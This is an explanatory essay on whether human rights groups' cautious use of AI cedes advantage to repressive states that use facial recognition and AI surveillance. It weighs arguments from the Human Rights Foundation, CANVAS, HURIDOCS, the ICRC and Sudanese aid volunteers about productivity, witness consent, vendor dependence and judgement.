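# Does cautious AI adoption by civil society cede ground to repressive states?

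## The actors, the tools and what "ceding ground" means

Human rights groups, independent newsrooms and other civil society organisations disagree about how much they should use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that punish peaceful critics already use it to identify protesters, sift through online posts and spread propaganda, while many groups that oppose them use it little or under strict rules. Some activists argue that this restraint gives the state an advantage, or "cedes ground". Others answer that it protects the witnesses, sources and members who would suffer if information leaked. Some campaigners would rather stop states from buying such systems, and companies from selling them, than try to match the states' use of AI.

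Georgia's interior ministry has signed six contracts since 2013 for a facial recognition system called Polyface, made by the Moscow company Papillon AO. *Seen and Silenced*, an investigation by the European digital rights watchdog AlgorithmWatch, traces those contracts and draws on interviews with people the cameras had caught. A lecturer who appears under the name Nino got a call from a court in March 2025 about a protest two and a half months earlier. The software had matched her face in camera footage, and the court fined her 5,000 lari (about €1,620) for blocking a road. Five months later the state froze her bank accounts, and she has largely stopped protesting.

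HURIDOCS, a non-profit that builds open-source software for human rights groups, including some that uses machine learning, restricts how its own staff use AI. Its *Internal AI Governance Policy and Framework* (2026) bars them from putting sensitive or partner-submitted data into an AI tool without clearance from an internal oversight group. Sensitive data includes anything about an identifiable person, so a witness statement from a partner stays out of ChatGPT by default. Staff may still use approved tools to draft emails, write code or translate harmless text, and they used ChatGPT to frame the first draft of the policy itself.

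### Who is involved

A civil society organisation here means any group independent of government and business, such as a charity, a rights monitor, a community association or an independent newsroom. A human rights defender is anyone who works, alone or with others, to protect other people's rights. They face repressive states' ministries, police forces and intelligence services, and the firms that supply them. These states can also reach people who have left the country. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) uses "transnational repression" for what states do beyond their borders to silence critics and deter human rights work. AI providers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that run a model on their own computers and give users access to it. They may have customers on either side. The people named in defenders' files are also involved, though they often have little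 say in any of this.

A repressive state, whatever its formal system of rule, uses its power to silence or punish peaceful critics. Georgia shows why a list of dictatorships would be an inadequate definition. It became a candidate for European Union membership in 2023, after two decades in which law and practice protected free expression. By the end of 2024 it had raised the penalty for blocking a road tenfold and made it an offence to cover one's face at a protest. Its interior ministry had by then owned Polyface, a facial recognition system, for more than ten years.

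Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, put the point to a wider test. They compared six AI systems, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, expecting the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ sharply by type of regime. The features did not sort that way. Merged databases and weak oversight turned up in democracies and autocracies alike. Their design tilts somewhat toward that result, since they looked for features that enable abuse and left the ones that restrain it to later work. Their own cases also contain a difference worth keeping in mind. Amsterdam scrapped its welfare-fraud model after audits found bias. Moscow introduced its metro system as a way to pay fares by face, police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests by 2022, and it is still expanding. (So, admittedly, are the British and American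 police systems in the set.)

Hungary, an EU member, is a harder case. In March 2025 its parliament rushed through amendments that criminalised LGBTQI+ demonstrations and widened the use of facial recognition. In the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly*, three Hungarian groups objected that police could now use facial recognition in every petty-offence case. Such groups fear a chilling effect, meaning that people withdraw from lawful speech or protest because they think someone is watching. Nino's withdrawal fits this description, but a record 200,000 to 300,000 people still marched at Budapest Pride that year, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*.

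### The tools

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts it into a string of numbers, and compares that string with others computed from labelled photographs. The operator chooses how close a resemblance counts as a match, and a looser setting finds more of the people sought but also wrongly matches more strangers. Polyface draws on Georgia's civil registry, so police can identify someone who has never had a police record. From tender papers, the maker's documentation and camera clips, AlgorithmWatch identified three ways the ministry may be using it. A camera can scan a crowd automatically, pausing on each face; an operator can zoom in on one person and search; or the software can raise an alert when someone on a preloaded list walks past. Police can also search old recordings, which helps explain how a summons can arrive months after a protest.

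A large language model is a program that has learned, from billions of pages of text, to predict which word comes next. This lets it write, translate, summarise, classify and code. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people use one through conversation. Prediction also explains the best-known fault of these models, called hallucination, in which they produce plausible falsehoods as fluently as facts. The same abilities are useful to rights monitors, who can have a model sort thousands of testimonies by type of abuse, and to censors, who can have it sort posts by type of dissent. Related systems make synthetic media, which are images, sound or video that AI has produced or substantially altered. Generated text and synthetic media can both be used in an influence operation, a covert and organised effort to sway opinion or discredit people, often through fake accounts.

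An AI agent is a language model with tools and accounts attached, so it can carry out a task in several steps. The user states a goal, and the model picks an action, such as searching a mailbox or running code, reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the job finished. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York non-profit that backs dissidents, had mainly studied how dictators use AI. It dates its change of heart to January 2026, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread widely (*How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, 2026). Agents require far more trust than chatbots because they need access to the user's mailbox and files. One participant in a focus group run by CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil society groups, suggested, as a rule of thumb, giving the tool no permission you would refuse a junior member of staff.

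Who can read a user's prompts depends on where the model runs. When a provider runs it, prompts go to the company's computers. The company can read them and may store them, and a government may be able to demand them. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's involvement. When it runs on the user's own machine, it is called a local model, and the prompts never leave that machine. On a rented server, the same model is still open-weight but not local. Running a model locally takes a capable computer and some skill, and the model is usually weaker, although the Human Rights Foundation argues that the newest open-weight models are all any activist needs. A downloaded model also keeps what its maker trained into it. *Autocrats’ Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society* (Kerley, 2025) points to the built-in censorship of subjects like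 Tiananmen Square in popular Chinese open models. A compromise is to run the model on a server inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor meant to stop the server's operator from reading what it computes there. Since May 2026 the foundation has offered activists a choice between a model run this way and a leading commercial one whose provider can read everything. Users who choose the sealed option must still trust the chip and whoever configured it.

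### Four things people call caution

The simplest form of caution is not using AI at all. STEM Plus, an organisation in Ethiopia, told CIVICUS that it does not use AI because of unresolved ethical, legal and human rights concerns. Another respondent avoids AI because the group values human contact and doubts that AI can provide it.

Other groups limit AI to certain tasks or certain data. A Ukrainian respondent uses it only for administration and data processing. A group that works with vulnerable LGBTQI+ people uses it for research and communication but uploads nothing that could identify them. AlgorithmWatch, the organisation that exposed the Georgian contracts, uses generative AI under guidelines that sort information into tiers. Public material may go into any tool, and internal documents without sensitive content may go into selected tools. Personally identifiable information may not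 go into any tool, whatever safeguards the vendor promises.

A written policy differs from either, since it may permit a great deal. WeMove Europe's *AI Policy* sorts uses into acceptable, restricted and prohibited, and one of its stated aims is to help teams benefit from the technology. Olgado writes in *Slowing down without standing still* that colleagues at HURIDOCS were already experimenting before anyone wrote a rule, and that the drafters wanted to avoid both a sweeping ban and a rush to each new tool. The usual alternative to a policy seems to be unsupervised use. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2025) describes activists using chatbots for work on their own judgement, in organisations that almost never have a policy. Writing a policy therefore seems unlikely to cede ground, and it may well lead hesitant staff to use AI more.

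"Cautious adoption" here means refusing AI, delaying it, or limiting it to certain tasks, tools or data because of the harm it might do. It does not include campaigning against state use of AI, because a group can do that while using AI agents itself. When the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association criticized an interior ministry department's purchase of 30 facial recognition cameras, as The Messenger reported, it took a position on police conduct and none on its own software.

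Many groups use little AI because they lack money, skills, a reliable connection or a model that works in their language, not because they are cautious. A Guatemalan human rights organisation blames a funding crisis. A Zimbabwean media foundation cannot use the free tools because they work mostly in English and its audiences mostly use other languages. Among CIVICUS members that use no AI, respondents cited money and technical skill more often than ethics. *Closing the Gap* (2025), by CANVAS, a centre that trains nonviolent activists, describes the whole problem in these terms, with tools and training reaching activists a year or more late.

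A group that lacks only capacity would start using AI if it had funding, training and good language support, while a cautious group would still hold back. Some groups do not fit neatly into either category. A Ugandan group that works on gender-based violence keeps AI out of its core programmes because the tools handle local languages and culture poorly, and a bad answer could hurt someone. That group is cautious, but better models would remove its reason for caution. The distinction still matters when deciding what to do, because urging the Guatemalan group to be bolder would achieve nothing.

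### What the claim amounts to

A group cedes ground when it loses capacity or influence, relative to the state, that it would have kept had it used AI more. Protesters in Tbilisi lost ground once the cameras began to identify them. Whether anyone ceded it depends on whether some use of AI by the protesters, or by the lawyers and monitors who support them, would have prevented the loss. A chatbot would not have hidden Nino's face, but it might have helped her lawyers spot a pattern across hundreds of cases.

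An earlier debate about the internet raised some of the same questions. In 2010 the political scientist Larry Diamond popularised the phrase "liberation technology" for the networks and phones that let citizens report abuses, organise protests and monitor elections. He was more guarded than the phrase suggests, and described how China and Iran filtered the internet and used it to hunt dissenters. Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion* (2011), which became the best-known reply to the enthusiasts, argued that authoritarian governments were using the internet for propaganda, censorship and surveillance, and that Western faith in its freeing power blinded people to this. The Insider recalls David Lyon's more pessimistic view that a total "surveillance society" was inevitable. Kerley writes that studies of China's "networked authoritarianism" weakened the early optimism, and that several technologies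 people expected to spread power also created new means of control. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) adds that social media let organisers reach millions of strangers almost overnight, but may have drawn effort away from the local organising that makes movements last.

The present claim is narrower than either side of that debate, and more practical, because it tells activists what to do. It joins four propositions:

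1. Repressive states gain from AI.
2. Defenders use less AI than they could, and caution is the reason.
3. More use would give defenders capacity that matters against repression.
4. That gain exceeds the harm the use brings.

Few people dispute that repressive states gain something from AI, but it is unclear how much it adds to the laws, police and courts they already have. In Georgia, much of the repression came through fines and frozen accounts.

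For defenders' use of AI, the key question is whether caution explains the gap. If a lack of money and skills explains most of it, groups may well be losing ground, but advising them to be less careful would not address the cause.

The argument about capacity depends on who gains more from the same tool. Alex Gladstein, the Human Rights Foundation's chief strategy officer, argues in *HRF’s Alex Gladstein Discusses AI and the Future of Human Rights* that Putin already has lawyers, banks and design firms while ordinary people have none, so ordinary people gain more from AI. CANVAS also wants activists to use AI but concedes that no amount of resources can fully level the field. Participants in the Harvard workshop that Chenoweth and colleagues summarise mostly concluded that ignoring AI is "not a neutral default position" and probably puts democracy activists at a disadvantage, though they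 had come to a meeting about how movements might use it.

Weighing gain against harm would be awkward even with better data, because the two often fall on different people. An organisation that pastes testimony into a chatbot saves a week of translation, but the witness may get a visit from the police if the text leaks.

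## The case that caution hands the advantage to the state

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) compares refusing AI to challenging a computerised tyrant with a typewriter. His July 2026 essay, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, is the fullest statement of the view that restraint helps the state. CANVAS made a similar argument a year earlier in *Closing the Gap*, and Cevallos, who helps lead its AI training, published nearly the same text under his own name as *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (2025). The two organisations diagnose different faults, and the argument is strongest when it includes both. CANVAS blames funding and training that arrive too late, while Gladstein tells groups to "get serious" about tools they could already use.

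### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the claim that states will use AI whatever activists do. Activists' restraint would not lead states to hold back in return, as restraint sometimes can between bargaining rivals. No interior ministry would postpone a camera contract because a local rights monitor had refused to use chatbots. Abstaining therefore disadvantages only the group. The delay in training that CANVAS describes makes this worse, because a government can entrench its advantage before activists have adapted.

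The case rests mainly on the claim that small groups gain more than governments from the same tool. A ministry that already has designers and investigators gains a little extra capacity from an agent that does some of their work, while a group of four volunteers with no designer can now get design work done. Gladstein therefore expects agents to expand the power of small groups "dramatically" and that of dictators "incrementally". *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), from Harvard's Ash Center, lists difficult or costly jobs for which movements lack AI tools, such as background research, predictive modelling and power mapping (working out who can sway a decision, and who can sway them). Gladstein imagines a pro-democracy organisation in Turkey with twenty staff that feeds meeting transcripts, weekly updates and workplace chat into what he calls an organisational brain. It drafts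 the annual report in minutes, a job that would otherwise have taken the staff days or weeks.

None of this would help if only programmers could use the tools. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase "vibe coding" for describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it. Gladstein thinks activists can now build in minutes or hours, for ten or a hundred dollars, what used to take weeks or months and cost ten thousand or a hundred thousand. He doesn't itemise the figures, but it's hard to dispute that websites and simple apps have become faster and cheaper to build.

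Freddy Guevara, a Venezuelan opposition politician, makes the point less dramatically in *Using AI Now to Improve Movements’ Effectiveness*. He tells activists that they can start using AI today, often for free and without knowing how to code. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, acted on a similar view in July 2026. It held a hackathon in Berlin, sponsored by HRF, where activists and programmers used AI to build tools against Putin's party. Guevara and Navalny's colleagues work from exile, which makes mistakes less dangerous for them, though not for their contacts at home.

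Other people avoid AI because they fear leaks, and Gladstein suggests they use open-weight models. He argues that the newest commercial models don't make an agent much better, so a group that distrusts the providers loses little by not using them. HRF's August 2026 newsletter gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which it says performs nearly as well as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If this is right, a group can use AI without exposing its witnesses.

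But the open models that rival the commercial ones need hardware that few activists own. Gladstein concedes in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) that phone-sized models are too weak for the agents he recommends and that running AI on one's own device is still at an early stage. Most groups would have to rent a server, which means trusting someone else's machine again.

### What the Human Rights Foundation has done

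In its December 2025 newsletter, HRF promoted one report on the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI and another on Western research institutions that had worked with Chinese state-backed laboratories. The same issue advertised a hackathon in Austin on 17 and 18 January to build tools for defenders. So HRF was already turning to helping activists use AI in December, though Gladstein dates the shift to late January.

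Its main project since then has been Agent Camp, a training course that HRF runs with a company called Finite. Dissidents meet in person for several days to set up an open-source agent and learn to use it safely. Finite's app lets them choose between a commercial model and a sealed one, and Gladstein hopes this choice will become a habit. Activists already think about what to put in an email and what to put in Signal, the encrypted messenger, and he wants them to treat AI the same way.

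By November, HRF had equipped dozens of prominent advocates with AI assistants, including Leopoldo López of Venezuela, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Srdja Popovic of Serbia. Popovic co-founded CANVAS, so HRF and CANVAS are not wholly independent sources.

HRF's advice to these users is more careful than Gladstein's essays. On its toolkit page, *AI for Individual Rights*, HRF calls agents experimental, warns that they "are not privacy tools", and tells users to give them no sensitive information, credentials, private files or accounts. It suggests running them on an old laptop that holds nothing of value. For writing software, HRF does allow sensitive work, provided the coding tool uses a local or otherwise private model. HURIDOCS is, if anything, more permissive, since it lets staff put sensitive data into an AI tool if an oversight group clears it. The enthusiasts and the cautious disagree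 less here than the rhetoric suggests.

The advice also weakens the argument. Gladstein's case is that an agent can stand in for staff whom a small group could never hire. An agent doing a lawyer's job is of little use if it may not see the file. It can still do useful work on websites, campaign drafts, research in public sources and translation of harmless documents. But the Turkish organisation that feeds its staff meetings into an organisational brain seems to be breaking HRF's own rule.

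### Does a larger percentage gain narrow the gap?

Imagine that a group has 10 units of capacity, on some common scale for research, publicity and legal work, and a ministry has 1,000. If AI triples the group's capacity to 30 and raises the ministry's by a tenth to 1,100, the group gains far more proportionally, as Gladstein predicts. The ministry's advantage falls from 100 to 1 to about 37 to 1, but its absolute lead grows from 990 units to 1,070.

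In this example, the ministry starts with 100 times the group's capacity, so its lead shrinks only if the group's percentage gain is more than 100 times the ministry's. A group that triples its capacity narrows the lead only if the ministry gains less than 2 per cent.

Whether the ratio or the lead matters depends on what the two sides are fighting over. If they compete for attention in the same social media feed, the ratio matters, and the group's share rises from 1 per cent to a little under 3. If the ministry spends its extra 100 units on identifying and questioning protesters, the better ratio does not help the people being questioned. Other work depends on reaching a threshold. If a complaint to an international court takes 25 units of effort, the group can now file one, which it could not do before, however large the ministry grows.

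CANVAS seems to have something like the threshold in mind. It denies that activists are in an arms race with authoritarians and describes "a contest of skills over conditions" that movements win by using what they have well. This is easier to defend than Gladstein's hope of a level playing field, which the arithmetic supports only if the state gains almost nothing.

The advocates could make more of a more basic reply, which is that a group deciding whether to adopt AI has to take the ministry's 1,100 units as given. It can face them with 10 units or with 30, and 30 is better regardless of who gained more. The case for adopting therefore depends on whether the group's gain exceeds the harm, including harm to witnesses and sources, which the units above leave out. Relative gain matters for a different decision, whether activists should welcome the spread of these tools or campaign to slow it.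 Gladstein's November essay is largely about that decision, and defends open-weight models against the American companies and officials who, he writes, oppose them.

### Small states and contractors

Many of the offices that pursue dissidents, such as provincial police units and the intelligence services of poor countries, lack the resources of a rich ministry and are short of analysts and programmers too. By Gladstein's reasoning, an agent adds most to whoever has least, so these offices would also benefit. If AI triples such an office's capacity from 20 to 60 while the group's again rises from 10 to 30, the ratio stays at 2 to 1 and the office's lead triples.

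In September 2026 Anthropic reported that state-linked organisations, firms working for states and commercial spyware vendors had used its model Claude to build and run surveillance, some of it aimed at dissidents living abroad (*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, 2026). Anthropic had found and disrupted these operations between January and July. Three researchers from the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, see the cases as a sign that AI is enlarging this kind of repression and want the companies to help curb it (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, 2026). The cases show demand more clearly than effect, because a provider can see what a customer asks for but seldom what happens to the target.

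Poorer governments are also buying surveillance technology. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* cites research by the African Digital Rights Network, which found that 11 African countries had together spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built "smart city" surveillance. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) describes the wider trade. But camera networks are expensive and an AI agent would not replace one, so this spending is evidence that these governments want surveillance, but not much evidence about the effect of falling prices.

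A more telling example is PAUK ("spider"), a failed assistant project at the FSB, Russia's security service. According to HRF, the investigative outlet IStories found that officers would have used a chatbot to search news sites, Telegram channels, internal documents and personal data together. The project ended before it produced a working system, but a small team with coding agents could now attempt something similar for much less money, and the FSB already has the data.

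Rich states may also gain in a way that comparing staff lists doesn't show. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Dictators have many employees they can't trust, so they tend to promote the loyal over the able and govern badly. AI might let them replace some officials or watch them more closely, for instance by flagging changes in their spending or meetings without an informant. Gunitsky has doubts, as his title makes plain. But if autocrats manage even part of this, an AI agent is worth far more to a ministry than one extra designer. HRF reported in June 2026 that the United Arab Emirates plans to bring AI agents into half of its government operations within two years and will rate ministries on how fast they adopt them.

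The advocates' best answer to these objections is that a spyware vendor will use Claude whether or not a rights monitor does, so the vendor's gain is no reason for the monitor to abstain.

They can also point out that some governments act as though they fear the technology. China's top civilian intelligence official warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten Communist Party rule, and named AI-generated political content and data leaks among the dangers. The country's internet regulator is drafting rules that could require providers to give every agent a digital identity, record what it does and shut it down if it behaves abnormally. But the same rules would leave dissidents inside China with fewer tools they can safely use, so the gains Gladstein describes may go mainly to exiles and groups in half-open countries.

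Others doubt that AI helps repressive states as much as it seems to. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, reject the common view that AI is a silver bullet for authoritarians and argue that it has inherent weaknesses. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, accepts that AI gives autocrats gains in scale, speed and efficiency, but thinks they now find it far harder to hide corruption. Both works bear on how worried activists should be, but they don't settle whether a particular group would do better with an AI agent than without one.

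### The evidence so far

Most of the evidence that activists gain from AI comes from the people who run the training, and it mainly records what activists built. At the AI Lounge, a drop-in space at HRF's Oslo Freedom Forum in June, participants used agents to build more than 100 websites in two days, some documenting protests in Cuba and abuses in Belarus. HRF doesn't report how many of the sites anyone visited or kept up. Gladstein lists what activists have built, from online museums for political prisoners to apps for the families of people in jail, also without reporting use or upkeep.

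The most concrete case is that of Isabelle Hirs, a managing director at the Rising Tide Foundation who had attended an Agent Camp. After an earthquake in Venezuela, she used her agent to build a website for an emergency fund, with guidance on sanctions, and then a portal to handle applications. The fund went from idea to ten approved grants within a week. That was probably fast, though there is no comparable fund to measure it against. The case also involves a grant-maker doing disaster relief, with no security service working against it.

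CANVAS relies on a survey of its own activists and partners in which 97.1 per cent of respondents wanted to learn more about using AI in their work. CANVAS doesn't say how many people responded. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures demand for training, which fits poorly with the idea that reluctance holds activists back. Some of the examples in *Closing the Gap* don't involve AI. Signal protects messages with ordinary cryptography, and Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit searches phones for known traces of spyware.

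HRF could easily produce better evidence by comparing groups that have been through Agent Camp with similar groups that have not yet attended, and counting the cases filed, reports published and accounts compromised in each. Stories from alumni can't show whether the camp helped, because HRF invites leading dissidents, and many of them would have had a productive year anyway.

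## The case that caution protects people

Gladstein focuses on what a group could produce with AI, while people who defend caution usually start with those a mistake could harm, such as a witness whose statement leaks or a volunteer whose name is on a list. Few of them doubt that an AI agent can draft a report quickly. They disagree about whether safeguards are enough, so some favor refusing AI and others favor using it selectively.

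Some people think rights groups should refuse to use certain kinds of AI at all. In a short public statement, *Our Approach to AI*, the research organisation Centric Lab says it avoids everything built on large language models or on image and video generators, and asks collaborators to do the same in joint work. Its staff say they cannot separate the technology from an industry that grows through surveillance and militarisation. They also object to the land and water that data centres consume, and want to protect other sources of knowledge, such as oral tradition. They reject the technology "in its current form and context", which leaves room for them to change their minds.

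Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI* (2026), written for left-wing movements, adds a strategic reason for refusing AI. AI companies have bet enormous sums on products that are not yet profitable, and they need people to believe that nobody can stop them. On this view, a group that refuses joins something like a boycott, which might make the bets fail.

Selective users decide task by task whether to use AI. ECNL's *Learning as we go* (2025) calls AI "neither inevitable nor necessary" and says no employer should require it, but accepts staff using it for brainstorming, newsletters or a first translation. In HURIDOCS's *AI for Human Rights* (2025), a staff member warns against adopting AI just to "keep up" or to chase funding.

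If a perfect local model ran on an old laptop, a selective user could drop most of the rules about data, but Centric Lab would still object to the companies and data centres that produced the model.

### People who never agreed to the risk

When a woman tells a local monitor what soldiers did to her, she agrees to let the monitor hold her account, but not a technology company. The monitor cannot take the account back once it is out, and unlike a leaked password, a witness's face or home village cannot be changed. An anonymous Nigerian respondent quoted in CIVICUS's *Civil Society Deployment of AI* feared that exposing the personal data of LGBTQI+ people in Nigeria "could put lives at risk".

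Small risks also add up. Suppose that each case file a group uploads has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure. If the risks are independent, a group that uploads 200 files has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one exposure. A breach at the provider would be rare but could expose all 200 files at once. Nobody knows the true figures, but the people in the files would bear the loss either way.

Some volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network that delivers food and medical aid during the war, keep sensitive details out of AI tools. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, surveyed 89 volunteers and interviewed 15 of them, nine who had used generative AI in this work and six who had not. One interviewee, who works with women who have used the network's services, would not give an AI tool a handwritten list of them, even to have it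 typed up. Another has the model write a project's overview, then adds names and budgets by hand.

Three others described similar limits but also described work in which they seemed to upload names, numbers or original records. The researchers could not tell whether the three had removed identifying details first. This is a problem for selective use, which depends on exhausted volunteers applying a rule correctly every time. A flat ban is easier to remember, though people may ignore that too.

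Removing names may not be enough to protect people. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that language models can infer someone's location or income from context even after explicit identifiers are removed. HURIDOCS tells staff to mask or alter any identifying detail when they use translation tools, for example by making it more general.

The woman who guards the lists stores them in Drive, an online storage service. She thinks of AI tools as "open websites" and of Drive as safe, but a file in online storage also sits on a company's computers. The two differ mainly in their terms of service. ECNL warns that a provider may use what people type into a chatbot to train its model, and that the text could then turn up in answers to other users. If a provider reliably ruled that out, her objection to the chatbot would apply almost equally to Drive. The argument from consent is strong, but it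 is about where data goes, so a group could satisfy it by using a local model or by using AI only for tasks that involve no personal data.

### Dependence on a few companies

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) needs warring parties to trust it because they control its access to prisoners and civilians. Devidal (2024), who helped write the ICRC's AI policy, explains in *Trying to square the circle* how this need for trust shaped the policy. An organisation's choice of AI provider, or its decision to use AI at all, can change how communities and armies see it. A contract with a company that also supplies one of the armies could look like taking sides.

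Devidal also warns about lock-in, in which a group builds its work around one supplier and then cannot afford to leave. He thinks organisations count the labour they save in the short term and forget the experts, computing, training and staff time that AI requires over the years. Once a group is locked in, the supplier can raise its prices or change its terms, and a group that has let its own skills lapse has little choice but to accept.

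Dalia Ali, who co-led the Sudan research, also led an earlier study of how organisations weigh such concerns, *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The team interviewed 15 people for about an hour each between March and May 2025. Eleven worked on the environment, three in humanitarian aid and one in development, most of them at large international organisations. Two researchers independently coded every transcript, settled their differences over three rounds, and sorted the results into themes.

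Interviewees used AI freely for drafting, summarising and sorting data, but restricted or rejected it where it clashed with their organisation's mission or its control over its data. A head of digital transformation kept it out of recruitment and the handling of personal data over concerns about bias and privacy. A global head of data and AI turned down ChatGPT because it is not open source, and would not use AI to support decisions when nobody could explain the model's output. A director of IT chose Microsoft's Copilot because it gave the organisation more control over its data by keeping files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, though this also made it more dependent on Microsoft.

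Nine of the 15 complained about depending on outside AI companies, and one compared the relationship to colonialism. Some blamed donors' procurement rules, which kept them from trying other suppliers. Others said the better systems cost too much, which pushed them towards consumer tools with weaker controls.

The interviews are good evidence for selective use because they show which uses even people who work on AI turn down, but they can't show how many organisations refuse AI outright or whether refusing helped anyone. No interviewee came from a human rights monitor. All of them had a technical or strategic role in AI, and the researchers found them through a network of 27 organisations they already worked with on AI projects. People in such jobs have probably decided that AI has some place in their organisation.

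Some groups avoid dependence by building their own tools. CIVICUS describes Nuha, an open-source model from the Jordan Open Source Association that detects gender-based hate speech in several Arabic dialects. Nuha does only that, so a group that wants a general assistant will still need a model that a large company trained. But the company can't withdraw a downloaded copy of an open-weight model or start charging for it, so the argument about dependence is much weaker for these models than for ChatGPT.

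### Judgement and trust

When activists use a model to draft a public statement, they may save an afternoon, but newer members lose a chance to learn to argue the case, and the group loses a chance to find out where it disagrees. APC's *Generative AI Guide for Civil Society* (2025), written for Korean organisations, raises this worry about statements in particular.

The Canadian journalist Rhea Rollmann extends this concern to taking notes. In The Independent's *It's time for equity consultants and community organizers to ditch AI*, she says she often understands a meeting only while writing it up, when she notices a hesitation or something a speaker left out. Her evidence is her own experience, not a study. A Sudanese volunteer who uses AI shares the concern, and told Ali and colleagues that responders should learn to do a task themselves before using AI for it, or "instead of it being your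 assistant, you become its assistant."

A respondent to the CIVICUS survey feared an "automation of compliance", in which staff follow a model's recommendations without question and nobody can say who is responsible for mistakes. This would matter more to a refugee charity than to a shop, because people come to the charity for someone who will look at their case and stand up to officials.

Outsiders' trust is harder to protect than judgement, because it depends on what they believe happened. A team in the Sudanese network wrote a project proposal itself and used AI only to organise the text and make tables. The donors then told the team they thought AI had written the whole thing. The team had used the tool in just the way a selective user would recommend. (Some groups that monitor the far right have a further worry, according to *Ctrl-F-Resist* (2026), a set of interviews with them: they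 might have to explain the model in court.)

### What the written policies forbid

HURIDOCS's published AI policy bars staff from letting AI make final decisions about people, including whom to hire or dismiss and how much danger someone is in. Staff also may not publish AI-generated material that nobody has reviewed, or let AI state the organisation's views without human oversight.

The ICRC's rules are broader. Staff should not use AI where effective safeguards are missing, or where it erodes their ability to be physically present and deal with people directly. Devidal describes this as a precautionary approach, under which staff use AI only if it can make a tangible difference to the people they serve, so whoever wants to use a tool has to show that it can.

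Liberty in North Korea's *AI Policy* allows AI for research, translation and drafting, with review by staff, but prohibits using it to invent a refugee's story or to alter or paraphrase a direct quotation. These prohibitions address a harm that the rules on data don't cover, since AI-generated text could misrepresent a refugee without leaking any data.

APC comes closest to refusing AI. It "strongly" discourages staff and contributors from using generative AI to make anything it publishes, because it thinks the tools flatten people's voices and draw on writers' unpaid work. It doesn't ban them, because a ban would hurt authors APC exists to support, including some who write in English or Spanish as a second language and some disabled people who rely on AI as an assistive tool. Instead, it asks contributors to disclose what AI they used and reserves the right not to publish work that is mostly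 AI-generated.

### The people refusal fails

Critics reply that refusing to use AI also harms people. *Nonprofits and the double-edged sword of AI*, published by OpenGlobalRights, argues that organisations that fail to adapt may leave vulnerable people exposed to exclusion or harm. Anderson and Oso, writing for progressive organisers in the United States, call disengagement from AI a surrender.

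If a monitoring group has 5,000 witness statements in a language that only two of its staff can read, and those two can get through 1,000 a year, 4,000 statements will still be unread after the first year. Some of the crimes described in them may never reach a court. The witnesses did not consent to having their statements go unread either. They took the risk of speaking because they hoped someone would use what they said.

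In Sudan, the harm from not using AI can be more immediate. One volunteer imagined a girl having a seizure in a shelter during fighting, when taking her to a doctor would endanger her life, and thought asking a chatbot would be the quickest way to get help. Another was checking solar panels at a dialysis centre without a measuring tape and did not expect to be able to return, so he showed Gemini photographs to find out whether shadows would fall on the panels. The engineer in charge later said he had already allowed for shadows, so Gemini's answer served as a second opinion.

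One argument for caution draws on the ICRC's "do no harm" principle, which reflects a common view that an organisation is more directly responsible for harm it causes than for help it fails to give. This is persuasive when the organisation has never met the people it might help, but less so when it has taken their statements and promised to act on them.

Ali and colleagues add that war makes AI most useful where its answers are hardest to check. Bad advice about a seizure could kill someone, with no doctor there to catch the mistake, but the people in the shelter would otherwise be guessing. The researchers' other warning is harder to answer. Another volunteer, who worked on the front line, used to hide his phone or throw it away because armed men searched phones and treated messages as proof of support for the enemy. Any tool that required carrying a phone would have put him in danger.

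Rollmann rejects the idea of a trade-off. She compares making one to keeping shares in a weapons manufacturer because the dividends help the poor. The comparison holds only if a note-taking app does harm on a similar scale, and her figures cover the water and energy that data centres use as a whole, not the app's share.

A better defence of refusal is that groups can put their effort into other work. Alharaca, a group of feminist journalists from El Salvador working in exile, has slowed down in response to pressure to speed up. *New tech, new rules* (Davidson, 2026) describes how it brings its audience together in person and tells stories through board games and sound installations. That may well build a more loyal audience than faster publishing would, but it leaves the 4,000 statements unread.

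Groups that use AI selectively have the strongest answer here, because they have options besides a commercial chatbot or no AI at all. The monitor could translate with a local model, have staff check the passages that matter, and ask the witnesses it can still reach for permission. HURIDOCS requires consent from everyone involved when documentation identifies individuals. That consent would be hard to get for an archive of old statements, and a monitor that waits for everyone's consent may never start translating.

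### Does a translation model undercut a campaign against facial recognition?

The remaining argument for caution is that a group loses authority when it uses what it campaigns against. Rollmann thinks organisers model the society they want, so if they cut corners, they signal to others that doing so is fine. She expects critics to point out that her own phone and laptop contain minerals from abusive mines, and answers that existing compromises are a reason not to add another.

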